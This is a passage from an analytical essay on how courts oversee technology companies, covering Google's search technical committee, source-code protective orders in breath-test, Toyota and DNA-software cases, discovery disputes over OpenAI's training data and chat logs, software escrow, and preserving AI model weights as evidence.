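Two of the five therefore once worked for Microsoft, which owns Bing and is likely to receive Google's data. The conflict rule allows this because it covers only the previous six months. A stricter rule would have excluded some of the people who know how to build a large software product. But a company in Google's position will wonder how neutral such members can be. A judge might require members to disclose any shares or pension rights they hold in a likely recipient.

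### Secrets that belong to rivals

A committee that screens Google's competitors also learns their secrets. For instance, the business plan a company must submit to qualify for the data may describe products it has not yet announced. Google wanted enough of this material to challenge the committee's advice, but the plaintiffs feared that companies would stop talking to the committee if Google could see what they submitted.

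The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May mostly accepted the plaintiffs' approach. Google had asked that its outside lawyers and certain in-house lawyers automatically receive every third-party document the committee "considered" in making a recommendation, at the same time as the recommendation. The plaintiffs offered the information the committee had relied on for the important parts of its reasoning, without duplicates. Mehta chose the narrower rule because he thought automatic access would discourage companies from being frank.

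Google argued that this denied it due process, the constitutional right to fair proceedings, because it could not answer a recommendation without seeing the evidence that the committee had read and rejected. Suppose five companies tell the committee that they need fresh search data every day, and a sixth says that once a month is enough. If the committee recommends daily deliveries and relies only on the first five, Google may never learn about the sixth company, whose evidence would have helped its case most.

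Mehta answered that Google had found no authority giving a defendant the same rights after judgment as it has in discovery before trial. Google would still receive each recommendation, the reasons for it and the information behind those reasons. It could also ask for more information and take its objections to court. Mehta trusted the committee to identify what mattered.

The answer is reasonable for most recommendations, because Google has already lost on liability and the judge still reviews disputes. It is weaker in the example of the sixth company, since Google cannot ask for a document it does not know exists. A simple improvement would be to require the committee to summarise the evidence against its own recommendation, without naming the source. Google could then ask the judge for the details.

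The states led by Colorado wanted even tighter secrecy for business plans. No one on Google's side, including its outside lawyers, would have seen a plan unless Mehta read it privately and ordered its release. Mehta adopted a compromise proposed by the federal government. Google can see the information behind a decision to certify a company if it believes in good faith that it needs to, and the judge will resolve any dispute. He noted that Google might not need to see the plan of a well-known competitor.

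May (2026), in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*, reports that at a hearing on 23 June, Mehta said Google deserved more information about the committee and predicted that future disputes could be settled "very quickly." In July the committee's members asked for clearer rules on testimony and later jobs. According to Law360, Google has also complained to the court that the enforcers want unreasonable measures beyond what Mehta intended when he ordered the remedies.

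Mehta had expected the committee and its procedures to take one year of the judgment's six-year term to set up. That year ends in February 2027. In May, he refused Google's request to pause the data sharing because the sharing was still months away, but he ordered the Justice Department to give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access so that Google can ask again. The committee's first year has therefore tested its ability to start work and protect secrets, but not its ability to detect cheating, which depends on data sharing that had barely been designed.

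### Finding experts for an AI case

Hands-on engineers were essential in the Microsoft case, and Arnao and colleagues recommend them for Google too, along with people who have run investigations. A manager who once supervised a search team may not be able to tell whether a claim that something is technically impossible is true. For an AI model, the court would need a few more kinds of specialist:

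- An engineer who has trained large models could judge whether the disclosed data and code are enough to explain how the developer produced the weights.
- An engineer who has run models for many users could check that the disclosed model is the one that customers use.
- A researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could say what its activations reveal and how reliable the methods are.
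- A statistician who designs tests of models could distinguish a lasting pattern of behaviour from a few strange answers.
- A security engineer could protect the weights from theft, including theft from the overseers.

Google's committee has some of this expertise. Its members know about privacy, auctions and information retrieval, which suit an order about search data. The Justice Department says that Saretto also understands how AI and information retrieval fit together. But an expert on search data might not know how to test whether a developer has swapped one set of weights for another.

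The harder problem is that many people with these skills work for AI developers, often the defendant or its competitors. On 14 August, the Department of Justice and Google asked Mehta to approve a list of companies where departing members and staff could not work for a year (*Joint Status Report*, 2026). The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Google is already off limits. An engineer who left one of these companies to advise the court would give up many of the best jobs in the field until a year after the work ended.

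The proposal would let a departing member request an exception to the ban, but this would rarely help an AI specialist. The member would have to name the division they wanted to join at a listed company and state that their work would not support a search engine, search advertising or a generative AI product. An engineer who trains language models probably could not say that about a job at OpenAI, though an accountant probably could.

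Later employment is less of a problem for professors, but many AI researchers receive grants, computing time or consulting fees from developers. The Google judgment bars members with any conflict of interest that could prevent them from being fair, which might cover some of these arrangements. It also excludes anyone whom a party hired as an expert in the case, though these experts may know the product better than other outsiders do. Other cases need similar people too. Hale (2026) reported in *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules* that Google must also appoint an antitrust monitor in its advertising case.

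If a court relaxes the rules, an overseer who hopes for a job with the defendant may be too lenient, and one who hopes for a job with a rival may take confidential information there. A court could make strict rules less of a burden by ordering the defendant to pay departing experts during the year in which they can't work for a competitor. Investment banks often do this for employees who leave with sensitive knowledge. The payments would be expensive, but appointing people who can't do the work would be worse.

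A court could also keep a small permanent committee of people without industry ties and hire specialists for single tasks. An interpretability researcher might spend a month testing whether a model behaves as its developer told the court. The Google judgment makes this unattractive because it applies the same employment bans to staff and consultants as to committee members. A month's work would bar the researcher from jobs at the leading AI companies for a year. For short assignments, a better rule would forbid her to use or reveal what she learned and bar her for a limited time from working on products that compete with the one she inspected. She could then return to a university or an independent testing group immediately, though she might still have to wait to take a job at a rival laboratory.

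## Letting experts inspect secret code and data

Once a court has found a qualified expert, it must decide how that person may examine a secret product. US courts have mostly learned to do this in discovery, because parties to a lawsuit often need to read each other's code before trial. The judge sets the conditions in a protective order. The source-code agreement that Google's technical committee was still waiting for in May 2026 serves much the same purpose.

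### How a source-code protective order works

The federal court for the Northern District of California hears many disputes between technology companies, and it publishes a model order that lawyers elsewhere often adapt. Under that order, the company loads its code onto a computer in a secure room, with no connection to the internet or other machines. The other side's expert reads it there. She can ask for paper copies of short passages needed for a report or court filing, but can't print the code just to read it at home.

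| Rule | What it protects | What it costs the inspector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only approved experts may see the code, and the company can object to a name | Keeps the code away from competitors and their staff | The company learns whom the other side has hired, and may object to people who know the technology well |
| The code stays on an offline computer | Prevents copying and theft over a network | Travel, fixed hours, and no tools except those the company agrees to install |
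| The expert may print only limited passages | Stops her from carrying the program out a few pages at a time | She has to choose passages before she knows which ones matter |
| Someone keeps a log of visits and printouts | Helps to trace a leak | If the company sees the log, it may guess what she has found |
| She may not do certain work afterwards | Stops her from using the secrets for a rival | Lost income, and fewer experts willing to take the job |

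In patent cases, the model order bars people who have seen the most sensitive technical material from working on patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends. The usual reason for this rule is that someone who has read a company's code might help a competitor write a patent that covers it, perhaps without remembering where the idea came from. Some orders also bar work on competing products.

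The rule that the expert must use an offline computer often hinders her most. Programmers learn how unfamiliar code behaves by running it, changing something and running it again. If an order gives the expert the code to read but not the tools to run it, she has to work out by hand what she could have learned in seconds by running it.

The owner of the code may not be a party to the case. US prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running a bitcoin-laundering service and relied on software that traces bitcoin payments. When he named an expert to read its source code, the software's maker, Chainalysis (2023), filed a response and its own draft protective order. A company has an interest in making such an order strict, and a judge who has never reviewed software may find it hard to tell which restrictions are necessary.

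### A breath test, a car and a DNA program

New Jersey police used the Alcotest machine to measure alcohol in drivers' breath. Twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged its results. A 2007 order in their case, the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun*, gave an independent software company 90 days after receiving the source code to report on it. The special master who had heard the evidence then had 14 days to say whether the report changed his findings.

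The defendants' reviewers criticised the code's general quality, and an automatic checker flagged thousands of possible errors. The court did not accept that these problems made the readings unreliable, but one fault did matter. If a driver's first two breath samples disagreed too much, the machine required a third. The program had not set aside enough memory for the third sample, so the machine could print the wrong final result. Ordinary testing could easily miss this, because most drivers give only two samples. The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted the machine as generally reliable but ordered changes to its software (*State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, 2008).

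Finding the fault did not guarantee that the state would fix it. Five years later, the drivers' lawyers told the same court that the state had never made the software changes, but the court again upheld the machine's reliability, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

The inspection in *Bookout v. Toyota* was much longer. A 2005 Toyota Camry sped out of control in Oklahoma in 2007 and crashed, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger. According to Koopman (2014), one of the plaintiffs' software experts, Toyota suggested that Bookout had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. The plaintiffs blamed the car's electronic throttle control.

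*An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) describes how Barr, the other expert, led seven engineers who began reading Toyota's code in January 2012, in a secure room near his home in Maryland. Lawyers for many people suing Toyota had hired him, so no single family had to bear the cost. The room was about as big as a hotel room and held five cubicles, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). Guards made sure nobody carried paper in or out, or wore a belt or a watch. Barr spent more than 20 months on the review and wrote an 800-page report.

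He found that a single corrupted bit in the car's memory could stop one of the engine computer's programs. The same failure could disable some of the safeguards that should have caught it. In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could add punitive damages.

Engineers still disagree about how much the inspection proved. In *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, one participant pointed out that the experts had found plausible ways for the software to cause sudden acceleration, but nothing directly linking them to this crash. A corrupted bit disappears when the car is switched off, so inspecting the code could show that the failure was possible, but not that it happened that day.

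The third program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, belonged to New York City's crime laboratory, which used it to analyze mixtures of several people's DNA. It calculated how many times more probable the evidence was if a suspect's DNA was in the mixture than if it was not. In *United States v. Johnson*, police had found two guns in the apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying. The program's figure was 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

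Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in July 2016 that the source code was relevant, and became the first judge to make the laboratory hand it over to the defence. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer, reviewed the code and found that the program sometimes left part of the DNA data out of its calculation without a warning to the user. This could raise or lower the result unpredictably. The laboratory defended its method.

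Caproni's protective order barred Adams and the lawyers from discussing or sharing the code. The laboratory had used the program in about 1,350 cases, so many other defendants had good reason to want to see Adams's findings. In October 2017, Caproni lifted the order at ProPublica's request, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reported, and ProPublica published the code. By then the laboratory had switched to another program, so there was little reason left to keep the code secret.

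EFF and ACLU (2020), two civil liberties groups, later argued in another DNA case that any protective order on such code must be narrow because it restricts the public's right to follow a trial. Their argument is strongest where the state uses the same software against many people. A judge could keep the code secret and still let the expert describe a fault to other people it affects.

### When a court refuses

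Another DNA program, TrueAllele, belongs to a private company, Cybergenetics. In California, an expert for a defendant named Billy Ray Johnson (not the Johnson in the New York case) asked to examine its source code. Natalie Ram's *Innovating Criminal Justice* (2018) reports that the program's creator, Mark Perlin, refused because the code was a trade secret, even though Johnson's lawyer offered to sign a protective order. The judge declined to order disclosure.

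A California appeals court had given the main reason for such refusals in 2015, in a murder case against Martell Chubbs. State law protects a trade secret unless the person seeking it shows a real need. Chubbs had received a good deal of information about TrueAllele's method, and scientists had published studies of its accuracy. The court held that he had not explained why he also needed the code to test whether the program was reliable.

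The problem with this test is that a defendant may need to read the code to explain what is wrong with it. Accuracy studies show how a program performs on the samples the researchers chose, and those samples may never trigger a fault like the one in the Alcotest, which appeared only with a third breath sample. Heimdahl and Matthews (2020) stated in a sworn declaration that flaws in DNA and breath-test software often went undiscovered until someone reviewed the source code for a court case. A defendant had hired them, but the examples of the Alcotest and the New York program support their claim.

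That defendant, Lafon Ellis, got the code in 2021. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania (2021) ordered its disclosure over Cybergenetics' trade-secret objection, reasoning that the DNA evidence was central to the case against him. The court relied partly on a New Jersey decision about the same program, issued earlier that month. *Litigating DNA Software Panel* (Matthews, 2022) adds that the protective order covered substantially more than source code. This is sensible because an expert also needs the design documents and test records to know what the program was supposed to do.

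The two lines of cases suggest that a court should weigh the need for disclosure against the harm it would cause the owner. If a protective order can prevent most of that harm, a fairly modest showing of need ought to be enough.

### OpenAI's training data

Copyright owners have used these methods in lawsuits against AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and a federal court in New York later combined its case with those of other publishers and authors. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery. The publishers want to know how much of their work OpenAI used to train its models and how often ChatGPT reproduces it.

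At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. It proposed an inspection room in San Francisco, where the publishers' experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI supplied. The court agreed. In a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026, the publishers say that the first week of inspection brought nearly a dozen disruptions, and that OpenAI refused to install some of the software they needed and shut down searches that were still running (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

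In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The publishers said at the time that they had no reason to think this was deliberate, but that they had to redo a week of work. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* attributes the loss to a settings change that the Times had requested. OpenAI says the change wiped only the folder structure on a temporary drive, which the Times should not have been using for storage, and that the publishers could rerun their searches.

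These accounts differ less than they seem to, because thousands of result files without their folders may all survive and still be nearly useless to someone who needs to know which article came from which dataset. Whoever was at fault, the inspectors' work was stored on a computer that the other side controlled. A protective order could prevent such a loss by giving inspectors an encrypted backup that the company cannot read or change.

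The publishers then spent three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run instead, which they now say was unnecessary. OpenAI had an internal project called Giraffe, which studied how its models reproduce existing text. According to the motion, an OpenAI witness admitted in April 2026 that the company could already search its training data and chat logs for the publishers' work, and had done so. OpenAI disputes this account. It told the court in August that the publishers' motion rested on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterisation of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

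### Twenty million conversations

The publishers asked for the logs of users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion logs. They later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The publishers expected to receive the whole sample, but OpenAI expected to search it and hand over only the relevant part.

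OpenAI (2025) presented its objections to Judge Stein in December. It said it was removing names, contact details and identifying numbers from the logs, but argued that a conversation about someone's immigration status or finances is still private without the name. It also argued that the users had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object. OpenAI noted that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its employees' conversations with a tool built on OpenAI's models.

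OpenAI proposed searching for the publishers' names and for sequences of words that matched their articles. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant in this sense, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. They could study the rest through labels that describe a conversation without revealing its text.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. She reasoned that the ordinary conversations were relevant too, because OpenAI's defence of *fair use*, the rule that allows some copying without permission, depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the protections she found sufficient: a sample much smaller than the tens of billions of existing logs, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order already in force. Stein upheld her order in January 2026. He considered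 the users' privacy interest weaker than in an earlier wiretap case, because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

Wang was right that OpenAI should not rely on ordinary conversations its opponents can't check. This point doesn't fully answer the privacy objection, because the publishers could have tested OpenAI's defence on a much smaller random sample and searched the full 20 million conversations only for copied text.

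In December 2025, OpenAI produced a first version with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation, which it had made with an AI tool. Wang called the data "unusable," and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, close to the end of discovery. The publishers complain that the second version still hid some of their names and web addresses, which they needed to search for. Google's first offer of search data in Europe had the same defect.

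According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, and that the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. OpenAI's figure works out to about one reproduction per 830,000 conversations. At that rate, 20 billion conversations would contain about 24,000 reproductions.

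The publishers argue against applying the rate to ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI deleted about a million of the conversations they had selected and substituted others, and it replaced many more because of a processing error. The publishers say the resulting sample has too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web. They have asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. OpenAI had publicly opposed keeping chats that its users wanted to delete.

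In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further set of 88 million conversations, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. These date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block the reproduction of protected text, so they should better show what the model did by itself. In May, OpenAI told the publishers that 78 million of the conversations had been on a machine in the inspection room since April 2025. The publishers had not known this and had spent months fighting for data they could already have opened.

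Both sides have since asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. The publishers, who are asserting rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for his ruling in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### Evaluations, code and weights

The OpenAI orders gave access to data and logs. The publishers also wanted the results of *evaluations*, tests that a developer runs to measure how its model behaves. They asked Wang to make OpenAI produce relevant evaluations from after the lawsuits began, or at least list those it was withholding as legally privileged. She refused, but left them free to ask again. Evaluation results are among the most useful things a court could obtain, because the developer has already run the tests. But a developer can easily withhold them as privileged if lawyers commissioned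 the tests.

Getting evidence from a developer that nobody in the case has sued is even harder. Authors and publishers suing Meta wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose, among other things, how well their models write literary works. A magistrate judge denied their request in September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026).

An order can also fail because nobody can find the records. In another case against Meta, authors say the court has twice told the company to produce the history of commands typed on the computers it used to download books. PayAuthors' *Authors say Meta has produced no server command logs from its torrenting* (2026) reports that by October the authors had received none of it, and that Meta said it was still searching.

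The image generator Midjourney has accepted the most generous arrangement for sharing training data. Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios are suing it for copyright infringement. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes a 29 September order based on an agreement between the two sides. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train several generations of its models, along with their captions, into cloud storage. The studios' lawyers and experts control that storage, and Midjourney can't enter it. A named person must swear that nothing is missing, and the studios can question that person under oath. The two sides share the costs.

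This avoids most of the problems that arose in San Francisco, because the studios can install their own software, work when they like and keep their results. It suits training data that came largely from other people, but a developer would resist it much more strongly for its model's weights.

None of these orders covers weights or the code that trained the models. Copyright owners can show copying from the training data and the models' answers, so they need the weights and code less than other plaintiffs might. Someone who wanted to prove why a model behaves as it does would have to ask for more, and could not rely on the copyright orders as precedent for it.

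### What makes an inspection work

The Alcotest reviewers had 90 days and Barr's team had more than 20 months, and both found specific faults. The shorter review was enough partly because its question was narrow. The machine prints one number, which a reviewer can trace back through the program to the sensor. In an AI case, the question "How much of our work did you use?" has no such limit. A judge could narrow it by choosing a thousand articles at random and asking the experts to check which are in a given dataset.

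Inspectors also need to run what they inspect. Barr's theory became much more convincing when tests on a real Camry showed that stopping the program he had identified could leave the throttle open. To test an AI model, experts need a working copy with the same settings and surrounding software that customers use. The court should have the experts list their tools in advance and start counting their inspection time only when everything runs, since the publishers lost much of their first week to problems with the inspection room.

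Experts can inspect code faster because they know what it should do. According to the *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (2021), Adams had inspected both New York's DNA program and a competing one, STRmix. Someone with that background is more likely to notice missing data than a good programmer who has never worked on DNA evidence.

Before paying for any of this, a court should make the company state under oath what searches and tests it has run and what tools it has to run more. Whoever signs the statement should know the systems well enough to answer questions about it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports that Wang found OpenAI's witness had not been properly prepared for his first deposition. He testified again 19 months after the hearing at which OpenAI proposed the inspection room.

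## Placing source code or model weights in escrow

If a company deletes an old version of its source code or model weights, or goes out of business, an expert may have nothing left to inspect. Escrow guards against this by placing a copy with a neutral third party in advance.

### How an escrow agreement works

Three parties usually sign an escrow agreement: the owner of the software, the customer who depends on it, and an escrow agent, a company that stores the deposit. The customer normally pays the agent, partly because an owner close to bankruptcy might stop paying. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the standard terms of NCC, a British agent, give the owner 30 days to deposit the code.

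Software changes, so the owner has to keep replacing the deposit. When the film-streaming company FilmFlex hired Piksel to build its online platform, their contract required a new deposit after every material change, and at least every three months.

Somebody should also check what the agent has received. Ezel's *Source Code Escrow Agreement*, a contract template for New York, offers three levels of checking. At the first, the agent compares the files with a list; at the second, an expert reviews whether the deposit is complete; and at the third, an expert uses the deposit to build the program on a clean computer. The clean computer matters because programmers' own machines often contain tools that nobody remembered to deposit, so the code builds only on those machines. A successful build doesn't prove that the result is the program the customer uses, so the expert should also run the two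 side by side.

The escrow agent hands over the code if a *release event* occurs. Owners readily agree to release the code if they go out of business. They are warier of releasing it for poor support, because poor support is easy to allege. They usually resist releasing it after a change of ownership, because that condition could deter a buyer.

The customer also needs permission to use the code. Crowell & Moring's *Untangling a Messy Dispute* (2021) summarises *Epazz v. National Quality Assurance*, in which a software supplier's new owner let support lapse. The customer stopped paying, obtained the code from the escrow agent and hired another firm to maintain it. The supplier sued for theft of trade secrets and lost, because the contract gave the customer the right to use the code after a breach. The escrow agreement did not require the customer to keep paying.

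### What goes wrong

FilmFlex had a harder time getting its code. Its main contract with Piksel listed five release events, including the appointment of another contractor for the platform. The two companies then signed NCC's standard escrow form, which had a narrower list that left out that event. The form was so general that it covered the death of an individual owner, although Piksel was a company.

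In September 2014 FilmFlex asked Piksel directly for the code. Piksel sent a file that FilmFlex called functionally useless. FilmFlex hired another contractor that November and demanded that the code be released. Piksel refused, arguing that the later escrow form had replaced the list in the main contract. The High Court of England and Wales (2015) rejected this argument and held that Piksel had to join FilmFlex in telling NCC to release the code. The judge gave more weight to terms the companies had written for themselves than to a printed form.

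FilmFlex had paid more than £7 million for the work and had a strong case. Even with an expedited trial, it waited at least three months after hiring the new contractor. Escrow agents dislike risk, and if the owner objects, many agreements let them hold the code until a court decides. A hospital with a broken ward system could not wait that long. A court that orders a deposit should therefore name one person to decide disputes within days, and list the events that trigger release in a single document.

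Fieldfisher's *Source code escrow* calls such cases "as instructive as they are rare." Mezrich's *Source Code Escrow* (2001) argued that businesses may not need escrow at all, partly because agents so seldom release anything. Rarity alone isn't a convincing reason, since people also pay to insure against rare disasters. A better reason for doubt is that the code may be useless when it arrives. Owners forget to update deposits, and they document code badly. The customer may have no programmers who can understand the code, or may lack other programs it needs to run. A full build from the deposit would reveal missing programs, but the customer would still need programmers who understand the code.

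### If the owner goes bankrupt

In a US bankruptcy, the trustee managing the failed company's affairs can reject contracts that burden it. In 1985 a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company use this power to cancel a customer's licence to a metal-coating process. Software customers worried that they could lose their licences just when they needed them, and in 1988 Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

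If the trustee rejects a licence, section 365(n) lets the customer either treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep its rights to the technology for the rest of the contract. If it keeps them, the trustee may not interfere with the customer's right to get the technology from someone else. The Virginia IT Agency's *Bankruptcy of supplier* explains that this protection extends to a supplementary contract such as an escrow agreement.

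The customer must keep paying full royalties, with no deduction for the services it has lost. The law firm Finnegan notes that the bankrupt company no longer has to maintain the software, train users or supply new versions. The customer also keeps only the rights it had when the bankruptcy began. Virginia therefore advises its agencies to obtain a present right to use and repair the software, even while the escrow agent still holds the code. A promise to grant that right later could be worthless, because the trustee might refuse to honor it.

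Section 365(n) protects people who hold licences under contracts, so someone who is entitled to the deposit only under a court order may not qualify. The order should therefore require the company to sign an ordinary licence and escrow agreement with the intended recipients. Most customers of closed AI models only use a service over the internet, so they may have no licence to the underlying technology for section 365(n) to preserve.

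### North Carolina's voting machines

A legislature can make escrow compulsory. In the 2004 election, voting machines in North Carolina lost more than 4,500 ballots. The state responded with *§ 163-165.9A. Voting systems* (2005) of the North Carolina General Statutes, which required every supplier of voting systems to deposit in escrow all software relevant to how its system worked. The deposit had to include source code, the scripts that build the program, design documents and a list of the programmers. The supplier's chief executive had to swear that the deposited code was the same as the code in the machines, and make sure that this stayed true. A deliberate violation was a felony, and the state could fine the company up to $100,000 per violation.

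Diebold, a leading manufacturer, sued the state elections board on 4 November 2005. It argued that it could not deposit other companies' software, including Windows, or name everyone who had written it, according to *Legal Actions*, a timeline on the website NCVoter. Diebold got a temporary order protecting it from penalties while it bid for the state's business. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) joined the case on behalf of Joyce McCloy, a local campaigner, and the judge dismissed the suit on 28 November.

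Three days later the elections board certified Diebold anyway. It also certified one competitor and conditionally certified another (Carlson, 2005, *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors*). EFF sued the board for certifying the machines without reviewing all their code, and lost. But Diebold still faced the penalties, and on 22 December it withdrew from the state's purchasing process. EFF says Diebold offered to help the state rewrite the law so that every supplier could comply.

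Diebold's objection had some merit, because it did not own Windows and could not hand over the Windows source code. EFF, which acted as a lawyer in the dispute, treated the objection as an evasion. According to Computerwoche's *EFF files suit over e-voting in N.C*, Diebold's spokesman said the state itself had concluded that none of the suppliers could comply. Its rival ES&S, however, said it would. The law would have been easier to obey, and nearly as useful, if it had required source code only for what the supplier owned, plus installation files and exact version numbers for everything else, since an engineer could rebuild the system from those.

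The duty is still in force. The current *§ 163-165.7. Voting systems* of the North Carolina General Statutes also requires suppliers to agree that a county will get the code if they go bankrupt or fail to repair the software. Suppliers must also post a bond of at least $10 million, which can pay for a new election.

Political parties and officials may have experts review the deposited material, but North Carolina took years to settle how. The North Carolina Office of Administrative Hearings' *08 NCAC 04 .0308 and .0309* (2022) contains the elections board's first proposed rule, which the board withdrew after the state's rules commission objected. A revised rule, the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Authorized Access to Voting System Information in Escrow*, took effect on 1 February 2024, more than 18 years after Diebold's suit. It gives reviewers up to ten working days to read the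 code on computers that the supplier provides and loads. A better rule would have the escrow agent load the computers, because reviewers could miss a difference between the supplier's copy and the one in escrow.

### Escrow in antitrust orders

The Microsoft and Google search judgments did not require the companies to deposit code in escrow. Rivals needed usable information immediately, but material in escrow is released only after a specified event.

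A court could still use escrow as a backstop, with the code released to licensees if the company missed its documentation deadlines. This would probably have achieved little in the Microsoft case, because licensees still needed the documents after Microsoft offered them its source code in 2006. Escrow is more promising where a court makes a company sell or license a product to a buyer who will depend on the company's help for a few years, because the buyer could get the code if the help stopped.

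### What a usable model deposit contains

Weights are useless without the software around them. To run a large language model as its customers knew it, the recipient would need:

- the weights, in the numerical format that the developer used to serve customers;
- the architecture;
- the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number;
- the serving code, with exact versions of the other software it relies on;
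- the system prompts and the settings that control how the software picks each token;
- any separate filters or tools, such as a program that blocks dangerous requests;
- a description of suitable hardware, and test prompts with the results the developer recorded.

The small items matter as much as the large ones. With the wrong tokenizer, for example, token number 5,000 could mean "tax" instead of "river", making the model's input and output nonsense. To perform a check equivalent to a full build, an engineer loads the deposit on clean machines, runs the test prompts and compares the probabilities the model gives to each next token with the recorded ones.

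Storage is easy. A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, at two bytes each takes up

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes,

which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running the model is harder, because the chips have to hold all the weights in fast memory. With 192 gigabytes per chip, the weights alone need eleven chips, and the calculation needs more memory on top. Developers often round the weights to one byte each to halve this. Rounding changes some answers slightly, so the deposit should contain the rounded version if that is what customers used.

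A hospital that received such a deposit could rent the hardware, but it would have trouble fixing the model. Nobody can find and correct a model's mistakes by reading its weights, as a programmer can by reading source code, and retraining the model takes data, training code and specialists. Codekeeper, an escrow company, offers deposits that cover weights, version histories and training data, according to its page *What is AI escrow*. But a supplier can deposit only what it has, and many AI products send their users' requests to a model that another company runs. A start-up selling such a product can deposit its own code and prompts but not the model, just as Diebold could not deposit Windows. If the start-up builds on an open-weight model, it can include a copy.

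### Keeping old weights as evidence

A lawsuit over something a chatbot did may start a year later, after the developer has replaced the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) warns that a provider may silently update or retire a model before anyone investigates, so the system that caused the harm no longer exists. The paper proposes that providers take signed snapshots of the deployed weights and fine-tuning data.

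A developer can show that a model file has not been changed without giving anyone a copy. It computes a *hash*, a short string of characters derived from the file, and gives the hash to the court. If anyone later alters even one weight, the file's hash will no longer match the one the court holds. A match does not prove that customers used that version of the model. The developer should also keep the logs of the incident, since running the model again may produce a different answer.

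In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. Anthropic's reasons included research on past models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It did not mention lawsuits, but preserving weights would also help a court. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) describes the first full retirement under this policy, on 5 January 2026.

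The promise has two gaps for a court. It covers weights but does not mention the serving code or system prompts, and it ends if the company ceases to exist, which is when a customer would most need an escrow agent.

Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer is keeping such a promise. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the developer register a fingerprint of the archived file and regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still holds the file. In a common version of this technique, the checker picks blocks of the file at random and the developer has to prove it has them. If the developer had lost 1% of the blocks, a check of 460 would miss the loss just under 1% of the time (0.99⁴⁶⁰). The post estimates that storage would cost about $10,000 over thirty years. It concedes that a developer could register a file full of zeros, so an auditor would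 have to examine the original.

The post calls this strictly safer than escrow because it creates no new copies, and it is right about the risk of theft. At one gigabit a second, a thief could copy 2 terabytes in about four and a half hours. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that developers cannot take back weights they have released. The same is true of stolen weights. An escrow agent that usually guards business software would have to protect a file that foreign intelligence services might want.

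But a proof of retention doesn't help anyone run the model if the developer collapses. To preserve evidence, a court should normally leave the weights with the developer, register the fingerprint and forbid deletion until the case ends. A deposit makes more sense if the developer is likely to fail or has already destroyed evidence. The court could then have an engineer test the deposit on the developer's premises, encrypt it, and split the key among the developer, the agent and the court so that any two of them could open it. A thief who broke into the agent's storage couldn't read the file, and the agent and the court could still open it if the developer disappeared.

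Customers of a large closed model would probably gain more from time to switch than from escrowed weights they couldn't run. A court could order the developer to keep the old model available for six months after announcing its retirement. If the developer went bankrupt, a bond like North Carolina's could fund the servers during those months.

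## Enforcing, updating and ending an order

Most disclosure orders last for years. In that time the company may fall behind on its disclosures, find a loophole or replace the product the order covers, so the judge needs a way to respond.

### The tools

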